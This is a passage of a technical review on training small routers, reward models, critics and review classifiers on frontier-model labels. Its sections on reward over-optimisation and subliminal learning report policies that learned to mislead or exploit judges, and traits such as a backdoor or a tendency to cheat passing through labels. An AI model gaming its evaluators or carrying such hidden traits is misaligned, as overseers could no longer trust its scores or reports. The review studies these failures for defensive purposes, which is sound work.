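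In the best-known case of students beating their labellers, the students were much larger than a router. Burns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a GPT-4-level model on labels from a GPT-2-level one. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, the student recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two models, although it was trained only to match the weaker model's labels. Burns and colleagues called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

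Later work explains it mainly by errors that the student cannot or does not learn. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a simplified student that fits a linear model by least squares. They split the labeller's error into a part that the student is able to represent, with mean square E_in, and a part that it can't, with mean square E_out. The two models' errors are then

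labeller: E_in + E_out

student: A + E_in

A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student copies the part of the labeller's error that it can represent, E_in, and none of the part that it can't, E_out, so it beats the labeller whenever E_out is larger than A. Suppose A is 2 and the labeller's error is 5, made up of parts of 4 and 1. If the student can't represent the larger part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can't represent the smaller part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6. Li and Cai give an example with the same three totals to show that a labeller's accuracy doesn't determine how good its student will be.

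This means that a router with simple inputs can't copy some of the labeller's mistakes. A logistic regression that sees only the number of messages can't learn a labeller's bias toward confident prose, unlike an 8-billion-parameter model that reads the whole prefix. But the simpler router also misses real signs of difficulty, so its A is larger. Li and Cai's formula does not strictly apply to fine-tuned language models, which are not linear.

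A related result bounds the student's error by its disagreement with the labels, known as the misfit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives it as

student's error ≤ labeller's error − (misfit − ε)

where ε is a remainder term. It would be a mistake to read this as showing that disagreement with the labeller is good in itself. Analyses of this kind often assume that the student is capable of representing the truth, and a router that has collapsed to one answer also disagrees with many of its labels.

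*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) repeats Burns and colleagues' warning that a strong student may imitate its labeller's errors when they are easy to learn. Stopping training early can keep a student from absorbing these errors, but *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, within its mathematical framework, brief training on biased labels does not lead to the right answer even with unlimited data. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students of weak labellers still do worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels can ruin training when the new data differ from the old.

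*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studied ten pairs of models on data with misleading cues, such as photographs in which one type of bird usually appears against a particular background. It proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This could backfire with one-sided routing labels, because the student would be most confident about easy steps and about hard steps that the labeller consistently missed.

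Most of this research is only indirectly relevant to routers. A GPT-4-level student knows a great deal that its labeller doesn't, and weak labels may be enough to bring that knowledge out. A small router usually knows less than the frontier model that labels its data. It can still average out inconsistent labels and avoid copying mistakes that are too complicated for it to learn, but it has little knowledge to correct the labels when the labeller misjudges what a cheaper model can do.

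### Wrong labels in reinforcement learning

Wrong labels have a different effect when a developer trains the router by reinforcement learning, because the model then learns only from answers it produces itself. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the model never produces the wrong answer in the label, no attempt earns a reward and the model learns nothing from the example. If the model sometimes produces that answer, training reinforces it.

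In mathematics, many wrong labels are answers the model would never give. But a router choosing among three or four models will probably try all of them early in training, so most wrong labels will actively harm training.

The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, half of them with wrong labels. Early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate on both the mislabelled and the correctly labelled problems, because what it learned from correct labels carried over. Later, accuracy on the mislabelled problems fell behind accuracy on the rest. This is a reason to stop training early, but a developer needs some trusted labels to know when to stop.

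The same study improves results by replacing suspect labels with the model's own most common answer when that answer is stable and becoming more frequent. This would be risky for a router, because a router approaching majority collapse also gives one answer more and more often.

### Subliminal learning

Labels might also carry traits of the labeller that are unrelated to the task. In an experiment first released in 2025, Cloud and colleagues had a language model that preferred a particular animal write sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those sequences, came to prefer the same animal, although the data never mentioned it. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

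Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the two models to start from the same weights. In that case, training the student to imitate the teacher's output on any subject also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that a shared starting point makes a large difference but is not strictly necessary. They trained many small students on numbers from biased teachers and compared them with controls trained on unbiased numbers. The table shows how often a student was more likely than any control to name the teacher's animal, and the median rise in probability among those students.

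| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the transfer is weaker because the effect relies on directions in a model's internal activations that are partly specific to that model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the model. But Tang and colleagues also observed the effect when they trained all of a model's weights.

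Judgements can pass on a preference too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral Qwen model wrote number sequences, and a copy of it that had been told to love cats chose the best and worst in each group. Training on these choices raised the neutral model's preference for cats by 5.5 points relative to a control, and training on the reversed choices lowered it by 7.9. The choices reflected the bias unusually clearly, though, because the researchers subtracted a neutral judge's scores from the biased judge's before choosing. An ordinary labeller's verdicts would mostly reflect the quality of the work.

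In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) kept the judge's full score and found transfer in 17 of 46 usable combinations of student, judge set-up, type of text and pair of animals. The shifts were small. A score of 0.035 on their scale, within the range they observed, changes the relative likelihood of naming the two animals by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

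Routers often share neither weights nor architecture with their labellers, as when a classifier built on BERT is trained on tier labels from Claude or GPT. Such a classifier also learns from one word per step instead of long sequences, and a hidden trait of the labeller would matter only if it affected the choice of tier. The risk of passing on such a trait is higher if a company labels transcripts with an open model and then fine-tunes the same model as the router. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can pass on a backdoor and a tendency to cheat in agent tasks, though the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up. Even when the labeller and router start from the same model, ordinary labelling errors are probably a much bigger problem.

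### Overconfidence and soft labels

Consistent labelling mistakes make a student overconfident, while random ones make it underconfident. Suppose a cheap model suffices for 80% of steps of a certain kind, but the labeller can't identify the other 20% and labels every step "cheap suffices". The student learns to predict a 100% chance that the cheap model suffices. A router that uses the cheap model whenever this predicted chance is at least 90% will then use it on every such step and fail on one in five.

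A soft label is a probability instead of a single hard answer. If the labeller reports 95% confidence on each of these steps, a student trained on those labels learns to predict 95%, because cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average soft label. This is closer to the truth than 100% but still above the router's threshold. Soft labels keep the student from being more confident than its labeller, but they don't correct the labeller's overconfidence.

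If the labeller doesn't report probabilities, a developer can ask it the same question ten times and use the share of each answer as a soft label. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats such repeats as correlated measurements, each with some error. Because they are correlated, ten repeats contain much less information than ten independent answers would. A labeller that gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten produces a soft label of 0.9 for that answer.

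Soft labels can still help when the labeller is unsure between two options. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) analyses a simplified case in which a student learns from either the labeller's top answer or its top two. Learning from the top answer requires the correct label to be more common than each wrong one by a certain margin, while learning from the top two only requires it to be more common. For a router, the labeller could give two plausible tiers for a doubtful step. But neither condition holds if the labeller marks only 5% of the hard steps as hard, because the wrong label is then far more common on those steps.

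Soft labels can also carry more of the labeller's bias. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities picked up its preference more consistently, and after less training, than students that learned from its text. Training on full probabilities passed the preference between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Those probabilities covered the whole vocabulary, including animal names, and removing the animal names from training greatly reduced the transfer in related tests. Probabilities for three or four tiers would carry far less.

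Some overconfidence comes from how the small model is trained rather than from the labeller. When Khan and Misri trained Laya on only 143 examples for 54 passes instead of four, accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which could be chance, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 6.7 to 20.6 points.

The size of that gap also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Laya was overconfident with clean labels and underconfident with 10% random errors, but the gaps were similar, at 7.0 and 6.4 points. The two models would need opposite changes to a router's threshold. A developer should therefore use steps with known outcomes to check whether confidence near the threshold is too high or too low. Adjusting the router's confidence on more labels from the same labeller only makes it match how often the labeller would agree.

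## Reward models and review classifiers trained on model judgements

Developers can also use a frontier model's labels to train small models other than routers. A reward model scores a response, a step or a whole run, and developers use the scores to pick the best of several attempts or to train another model. A review classifier selects transcripts for closer review by a stronger model or a person. Both inherit the labeller's errors much as a router does, but the errors can do far more harm in a reward model, because a model trained against it learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

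### Learning from pairs and from steps

Most reward models learn from comparisons. The labeller reads two responses to the same prompt x and picks the better one, y_w, over the other, y_l. The reward model gives each response a score r. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into ratings, the chance that y_w wins is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The pairwise loss is therefore

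L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the winner scores one point higher than the loser, its predicted chance of winning is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. Such scores are useful for ranking attempts at one task, but they don't provide the fixed threshold for "good enough" that a router or a review classifier needs.

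A process reward model scores every step instead. Its loss is the same binary cross-entropy as for a router that predicts each model's success, except that y_t now records whether step t is sound:

L = −Σ_t [y_t log p_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − p_t)]

Developers often multiply the step scores to get one score for the whole solution. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77 and ten give 0.60, so a long solution scores lower than a short one even if its steps are equally good.

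Early reward models for language models learned from people's comparisons of responses, as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model make some of the comparisons, a method that became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two methods as still the main way to train models on tasks where no program can check the answer.

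### Three ways to label a step

The most useful comparison of per-step labels is in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team. They took about 860,000 solutions that Qwen models had written to mathematics problems and labelled the steps in two ways. In the first, a model finished the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. In the second, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each step. For human labels, they used PRM800K, an existing dataset.

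They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set and tested each resulting reward model in two ways. On ProcessBench, the model has to identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. In the best-of-eight test, it picks one of eight solutions and is scored only on whether the final answer is correct.

| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-eight accuracy |
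|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. The best-of-eight differences are small, and all three models did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step, which are more common on hard problems. A reward model that correctly marks these down loses points in a test that scores only the final answers.

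The student trained on the judge's output was also more lenient than the judge. Averaged over four sets of problems, the judge found the first wrong step in 46% of flawed solutions and the student in 31%, while the judge passed 93% of correct solutions and the student 97%. The student's F1 was about 15 points below the judge's 61.2.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the judge and the sampled continuations agreed on the location of the first error. A model trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, found errors about as well as one trained on the full set of judge labels. The team later released a 7-billion-parameter model, also trained on filtered labels, that scored 73.5, higher than the judge that had helped to label its data. Requiring agreement removes many labelling mistakes because the two methods make different ones, but it doesn't remove mistakes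 that both make.

Sampled continuations can be useful labels for routers. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a reward model, which evaluates whether a step is correct, and a value model, which predicts whether the solution will end well. Continuations measure what a value model predicts. Because a strong model can recover from a wrong step, its continuations are a poor guide to where the mistake is. But an escalation router has to predict whether the cheap model can still finish from the current point, and running the cheap model from there tests this directly.

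### Critics for agent runs

Since 2025, developers have trained similar models, often called critics or verifiers, on agent transcripts. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 151,837 segments of real work by OpenHands coding agents. Each segment runs from a user's request to the point where the agent says it has finished.

The team could measure how much of the agent's code survived into the final merged version for only 4% of segments, so it used OpenAI's o3 to label every segment for up to 24 features, such as whether the agent had misunderstood the request, skipped tests or frustrated the user. The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict these features and, where known, whether the code survived. The Qwen3 model takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 for o3.

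The team tested it on 148 SWE-bench tasks for which some of eight attempts had passed and others had failed.

| How the attempt was chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Critic trained on o3's labels and code survival | 73.8% |
| Critic trained without o3's labels | 63.6% |
| Random choice | 57.9% |
| Critic trained only on benchmark runs | 45.6% |

On the other 352 tasks every attempt had the same result, so over all 500 tasks the best critic's gain over random choice is about 4.7 points. The o3 labels clearly helped here, even though they describe behaviour and not success. But the result is fragile, because a version that predicted the share of surviving code, instead of whether all of it survived, did no better than the critic trained only on benchmark runs.

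On held-out real work, the best critic predicted code survival with an AUROC of 0.69. The critic trained only on benchmarks scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. When the target was whether the user's project accepted the change, adding o3's labels lowered AUROC from 0.64 to 0.58 but raised best-of-eight success from 57.1% to 72.1%. Because better prediction did not always improve selection, the developer has to test the selection directly, as with SWE-Router.

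Wang and colleagues also used the critic to choose training data for another agent. The agent solved 233 of 500 tasks with no training, 231 after training on random segments and 239 after training on segments the critic chose. The six-task gain over no training could easily be luck. Training on segments whose code had survived raised the total to 252, so choosing by real outcomes helped considerably more than choosing by the critic's predictions of them.

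In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) combined model explanations with test results. GPT-5.5 compared a successful and a failed run on the same coding task and explained what made the difference. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,390 of these explanations, then used reinforcement learning on a much larger set of runs, rewarding each verdict that matched the tests. Accuracy on about 43,000 test runs rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after training on the explanations and 78% after reinforcement learning.

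A verifier that always answered "pass" would have matched the middle figure, because 66% of the test runs had passed. Training on the explanations still helped, since the original model caught almost none of the failed runs and the model after the first stage caught 62%. Reinforcement learning raised this only to 64% and mostly taught the verifier to reject fewer good runs. On R2E-Gym, one of the three task sources, the final model was right 62% of the time, below the 68% from always answering "pass". All the runs came from one agent model, so the verifier's accuracy on other agents is unknown.

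Some critics write advice instead of a score. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a critic reads a coding agent's transcript every five or ten steps and tells the agent, in general terms, what is going wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the training labels from transcript prefixes, so they contain no information from later steps. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to imitate these labels. The best trained critic for each of six agents raised that agent's success rate on SWE-bench by 5.6 to 16.0 points.

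After this first stage, the student's critiques were still worse than Opus's. Another language model rated 132 critiques and judged 67% of Opus's both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the student's. A further 53% of the student's were broadly right but too vague. Gandhi and colleagues then had the student write ten critiques at a time, and Opus chose the best and worst. They trained the student on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which applies the pairwise loss without a separate reward model. The score of a critique y for an input x is β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where π is the probability that the student currently gives to the critique, π_ref is the probability it gave before this stage and β is a constant. This second stage added between 0.6 and 5.0 points, depending on the agent.

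### The judge in Agent-as-Annotators

A judge's verdicts can also determine which runs a student imitates. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) describes Agent-as-Annotators, a system in which Gemini 3 Pro explores websites and writes tasks, carries them out, and judges whether each run succeeded. When judging, it also sees hints that it wrote along with the task, such as the confirmation message that should appear at the end.

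Lù and Reddy trained Qwen3.5-9B on the 2,322 of 2,999 runs that the judge passed, and its success rate on 381 WebArena web tasks rose from 31.0% to 41.5%. Training on all 2,999 runs instead raised it to 37.0%. The difference is about 17 tasks, so filtering with the judge probably helped, but the gap could be noticeably different if the experiment were repeated.

The hints seem to matter a good deal. When the team removed them and judged 2,968 runs again, 632 verdicts (21.3%) changed. Only 144 of these went from success to failure, so the other 488 must have gone from failure to success. The paper describes the 144 as false successes that the hints had helped to catch, but the judge passed those runs with the hints. If the judge was right about the runs that the hints caught, they are among the 488. Those 488 would be about 70% of all the runs it rejected with the hints.

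With 600 runs each, a student trained on verdicts with hints scored 37.8% and one trained on verdicts without them scored 35.4%. The difference is nine tasks, which could be chance. Lù and Reddy did not use human labels to check whether the judge had marked failed runs as successes, and the judge was grading runs from its own model. Filtering improved the student in the ablation, but the judge may still have let through many failed runs for the student to copy.

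### Training against a reward model

In ordinary use, a router's errors occur only as often as the requests that trigger them. If it misclassifies one kind of request that makes up 1% of traffic, it misroutes 1% of traffic this month and about 1% next month.

Picking the highest-scoring attempt increases the share of failures that the reward model overrates. Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts are failures that the reward model scores above everything else. If the developer keeps one attempt at random, 1% of the results are such failures. If the reward model picks the best of eight, the share is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, and with the best of 100 it is 63%. Reinforcement learning increases the share further, because each round makes high-scoring behaviour more likely in the next. The model in training, called the policy, can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes without understanding them,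 because it is rewarded whenever it happens to produce behaviour that the reward model overrates.

Researchers call the result over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2023 by training policies against one reward model and scoring them with a held-out one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the gap between the two models' scores shows how far the policy has exploited quirks of the first. Over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

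Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels from a language model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores. They then trained three other models against these small judges. Most eventually received the full 9 points from their judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

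Policies trained against small judges that had also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning scored well with gpt-oss-120b too. The researchers read the responses and found that at least one of these policies had learned to mislead judges instead of answering better.

The usual test of a judge, which measures agreement on a fixed set of responses, gave little warning of this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning, but had scoring criteria from gpt-oss-120b, reached 89.7. An 8-billion-parameter judge that did reason reached 89.3. gpt-oss-120b's scores soon fell for policies trained against the first judge, but not for those trained against the second. Agreement on a fixed set is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the new responses a policy produces as it trains.

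Tasks with known answers provide clearer evidence because they don't need a second judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, with a judge's verdict as the reward. The judges were ordinary prompted language models, not models trained on labels. The table shows results for the half-billion-parameter policy with three Qwen2.5 judges. Wang set each judge's threshold at the start so that it accepted 80% of correct answers.

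| Size of judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at the start | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| 3B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

The judges did not change during training, but the policy shifted towards wrong answers that they already accepted, so an error rate measured before training did not predict the error rate afterwards. Many of these answers were fluent solutions with one bad step, such as a final sum of 31 that should have been 41.

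As a control, Wang used the correct answers as the reward. This raised the accuracy of the larger policy (1.5 billion parameters) by 5.4 points, but the smaller policy made no detectable gain in the same number of steps. The flat result in the last row therefore can't be attributed to the 7B judge alone, although the judges do seem to have caused the falls in the other two rows.

The effect can also occur without reinforcement learning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic loop for improving an agent, in which the optimiser gained points more easily by copying the judge's preferred wording than by being more precise.

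This matters more the harder the developer optimises. The OpenHands critic chose among eight attempts, and the judge in Agent-as-Annotators filtered the runs once, so agents had little chance to adapt to either model's mistakes. Hu and Chong suggest their verifier could serve as a reward for reinforcement learning where no tests exist. That would be riskier, since the verifier passes 36% of failed runs.

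A router that picks the model with the highest predicted score tends to pick one whose score is overestimated (the winner's curse), but the effect is limited with only three or four models to choose from. The risk is greater if a developer trains the router by reinforcement learning with a judge's verdict as the reward, because the router can learn which model writes text that the judge rates highly, even though it can't write such text itself.

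### Choosing which transcripts to review

A review classifier is more like a router than a reward model is, because it sorts whatever comes in and no model is trained to score well on it. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built one to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as those about medical or financial decisions. Their classifier is a probe, a very small model that reads the activations of the language model already handling the conversation (Llama 3.3 70B), so it adds almost no computation.

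GPT-4o wrote all the training conversations. At first it signalled high stakes with a few obvious words, so the team had it invent situations first and then write messages in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could classify too easily. The tests used six other datasets, most of them real text such as medical records and messages about mental health.

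The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on these datasets, about the same as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters prompted or fine-tuned for the task. A classifier can therefore learn a good deal about real conversations from synthetic ones. However, the probes still relied on individual words. One rated a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not when the word "emergency" was removed. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved the results.

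The tests were easier than real traffic in two ways. GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test sets, so the score partly measures agreement with GPT-4o, although people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels. McKenzie and colleagues also dropped conversations that GPT-4o rated ambiguous, which would be the hardest for a review classifier.

They then combined the probe with a larger model, which also judged the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median. The combination often matched the larger model's results at a half or a third of the cost. But half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell between the two groups. If only 1% of real conversations are high-stakes, the median falls among ordinary ones, and a developer would have to send conversations from a higher range of scores to the larger model.

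### When a miss costs more than a review

The right threshold for a review classifier depends on what its two kinds of error cost. If a review costs R and a missed problem costs M, and a review always catches the problem, then a transcript with probability p of a problem is worth reviewing when

pM > R, or p > R/M

At $2 a review, the threshold is 10% if a miss costs $20 and 0.4% if it costs $500.

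McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If it did as well on 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contained a problem, it would catch 43 of those 100 and wrongly flag 99 others. They give no single figure for a looser setting, but a classifier with an AUROC of 0.91, like theirs, might catch around 85% while wrongly flagging 20%. On the same transcripts, it would catch about 85 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 1,980 others.

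| What gets reviewed | Reviews | Problems missed | Total cost if a miss costs $20 | Total cost if a miss costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Strict setting (1% wrongly flagged) | 142 | 57 | $1,424 | $28,784 |
| Loose setting (20% wrongly flagged) | 2,065 | 15 | $4,430 | $11,630 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

When a miss costs $20, the strict setting is the cheapest. When a miss costs $500, the strict setting costs more than reviewing every transcript without a classifier, even though it passes 99% of the harmless ones. The loose setting costs less than either, although about 96% of the transcripts it sends for review are harmless. The best language model in the study caught 55% of the harmful transcripts at the strict setting, which would reduce the total cost at $500 a miss to $22,808, excluding the cost of running the model.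 At that miss cost, lowering the cheap probe's threshold saves far more than replacing the probe with a better classifier.

Low thresholds also make label errors more harmful. Random flips keep a classifier's estimates from falling to zero, so if a labeller flipped 1% of labels, every estimate would stay above a 0.4% threshold and every transcript would go to review.

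## Correcting labels with a small set of trusted ones

To correct a labeller's systematic errors, a developer needs evidence from another source, usually a gold set, which is a small set of examples with trusted labels from experts, answer keys or execution. A few hundred gold labels are rarely enough to train a good router, but the developer can use them to find where the labeller goes wrong and then adjust thousands of cheaper labels to correct for those errors.

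### Estimating the labeller's error

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Router*, do this for a router that chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one. For a query q, let m(q) be the average quality that the expensive model adds under the gold standard, and η(q) the average it adds in the judge's opinion. The labeller's average error is the shift

Δ(q) = m(q) − η(q)

A negative shift means the judge overrates the expensive model on queries like q. Meta-Router estimates Δ from the gold and judge labels and adds the estimate to every judge label. It then trains the router on both the gold labels and the corrected judge labels. The router uses the expensive model if its predicted m(q) is greater than w, the value of the extra cost.

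Suppose that on one kind of step, the strong model's average gain is 0.30 in the judge's labels but 0.05 in the gold set, and its extra cost is equivalent to a gain of 0.10. A router trained on the raw labels escalates to the strong model because 0.30 is more than 0.10. The shift is −0.25, so the corrected gain is 0.05, which is less than 0.10, and the router stays with the cheap model.

After correction, the individual labels no longer make sense as verdicts on single steps, but the router learns their average. Suppose the judge rates the strong model better on 40 of 100 such steps (a label of 1), the two models equal on 50 (0) and the cheap model better on 10 (−1). The corrected labels are 0.75, −0.25 and −1.25, which average 0.05 over the 100 steps.

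Mixing the judge and gold labels without a correction would not be enough to stop the router from escalating on this kind of step. With 900 judge labels and 100 gold labels, the average gain is 0.275, which is still high enough to escalate. The router would stop only if gold labels made up more than 80% of the total.

### Two ways to estimate the shift

Each query in Meta-Router's data has either a gold label or a judge label, so the shift can't be calculated by subtracting one from the other. Zhang and colleagues treat the label's source as if it were a medical treatment and the shift as the treatment's effect, which lets them use two estimators from causal inference. Here o is the label, t is 1 for a gold label and 0 for a judge label, and p(q) is the probability that a query like q has a gold label.

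The **R-learner** first predicts each label without knowing its source. Call this prediction γ(q). It then looks for the function Δ that best explains the remaining differences, by minimising

Σ [(o − γ(q)) − (t − p(q))Δ(q)]²

If a tenth of the labels in the example are gold, γ is 0.275. The average gold label is 0.225 below γ, and t − p is 0.9 for gold labels. The average judge label is 0.025 above γ, and t − p is −0.1 for judge labels. Dividing the difference from γ by t − p gives −0.25 in both cases.

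The **DR-learner** (short for "doubly robust") predicts gold labels and judge labels separately, as μ₁(q) and μ₀(q). For each example it computes

φ = μ₁(q) − μ₀(q) + (o − μ_t(q)) × (t − p(q)) / [p(q)(1 − p(q))]

and a final model learns to predict φ from q. The first two terms are the predicted shift. The last term corrects it, using the error on the label that the example really has. For a gold label, this multiplies the error by 1/p.

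Suppose the model for gold labels wrongly predicts a gain of 0.25, while the model for judge labels correctly predicts 0.30. The predicted shift is −0.05, but the gold labels average 0.20 below their prediction. Multiplying that error by ten gives an average correction of −2.0 on a tenth of the examples, or −0.20 overall. This brings the average φ to the correct value of −0.25. Like the estimator that Tsiourvas and colleagues apply to routing logs, this one is right on average if either p or both label models are accurate.

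A developer whose judge is a language model can avoid most of this by having the judge label the gold set too, which costs a few dollars. A model can then learn directly how the judge's labels differ from the gold ones. Zhang and colleagues don't test this simpler design. Their method is more useful when the cheap labels are human votes, which a developer can't collect on demand.

### The HealthBench experiment

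Zhang and colleagues tested Meta-Router on the 5,000 medical dialogues in HealthBench, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the expensive model and Gemma 3 12B as the cheap one. In each of 200 repeats, they kept 500 dialogues for testing, used gold labels for 100, 500 or 1,000 of the others, and used judge labels for the rest. The judge compared the two responses without written criteria. It overstated Gemini's advantage by about 0.47 on average, where a label of 1 means Gemini's response was better.

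The corrected routers did best, and their lead was largest with very few gold labels. Pooling the raw labels did little better than random routing, even with 1,000 gold labels.

However, the "gold" labels also came from a language model, GPT-5-mini, which scored each response against criteria that physicians had written. The same model was also the judge that worked without criteria. Zhang and colleagues call this a limitation, but point out that GPT-4.1 had matched expert grading fairly well with the same criteria. The experiment therefore shows that a few GPT-5-mini scores made with the criteria can correct many made without them. If GPT-5-mini makes the same mistake either way, the correction leaves it in place, and the test can't reveal it because the test scores came from the same model.

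Subtracting the judge's average error from every judge label did no better than pooling. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the error differs between queries. It probably does, but their test was unlikely to show a benefit from subtracting a constant. The test compares routers that send the same share of queries to Gemini, so only the ranking of the queries matters, and subtracting a constant barely changes the ranking. The correction could still help a developer with a fixed threshold a lot. In the worked example, subtracting 0.25 from every label is enough to correct the decision.

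The results also depended on putting both kinds of label on the same scale. When Zhang and colleagues skipped this step, the corrected routers were not clearly better than one trained only on gold labels. If the gold scores are rescaled, w needs to be multiplied by the same factor, or the router will compare quality and cost in different units.

It isn't clear which estimator is better. With XGBoost as the learning algorithm, the R-learner did best on HealthBench. On 676 law and finance questions from PRBench, with 50 to 150 gold labels, the DR-learner did best and the R-learner had no clear advantage. All of these tests involved routing whole requests between two models, so they provide little evidence about routing individual steps of an agent's run.

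Small gold sets also can't settle close decisions by themselves. If the gold gains on one kind of step have a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 gold labels of that kind give a standard error of 0.05. A measured gain of 0.05 is then only one standard error below the 0.10 threshold, and widening that gap to two standard errors would take 400 labels. Meta-Router can work with fewer labels because it assumes that similar queries have similar shifts.

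### Gold labels that miss part of the traffic

The correction fails where the two sources of labels don't overlap. If the gold set contains only coding steps, because tests can check them, while the judge labels also cover customer support, then p(q) is zero for support steps and the model extrapolates the estimated shift from code. The judge's bias on support steps may even be in the opposite direction. Garg and Sagtani's judge, for example, underrated the largest Gemma model on MMLU and overrated it on MedQA.

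Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping only the judge labels from the region where the gold and judge-labeled sets overlap, but they leave this for future work. Doing so would also remove all the router's labels for customer support. They recommend drawing the gold set from real traffic, which seems the better solution, perhaps with extra examples of rare situations. Experts will then have to label the steps that no test or answer key covers.

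Where an automatic check exists, Garg and Sagtani recommend running it alongside the judge and reporting how often the two disagree. They can disagree without the judge being wrong, because a judge may give credit for a good explanation while an exact-match check looks only at the final answer. Garg and Sagtani advise building the labels from whichever measure is closer to what the product needs.

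Without a gold set, a developer can't tell whether a judge's preference, such as one for long answers, is a bias or a preference that people share. Removing a shared preference can make the judge worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) gives an example from a set of machine-written summaries, where human scores also rose with length, with a correlation of 0.79. Correcting the judge for length lowered its score for picking out the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

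### Correcting an average

Sometimes a developer only needs an average, such as how often the cheap model succeeds on a kind of task. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, corrects such averages. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write the estimate as

(1/N) Σ s̃_i + (1/n) Σ (s_j − s̃_j)

Here s̃ is the judge's verdict (1 for success and 0 for failure) and s is the gold verdict. The first sum covers N examples that only the judge has labelled, and the second covers n examples with both labels.

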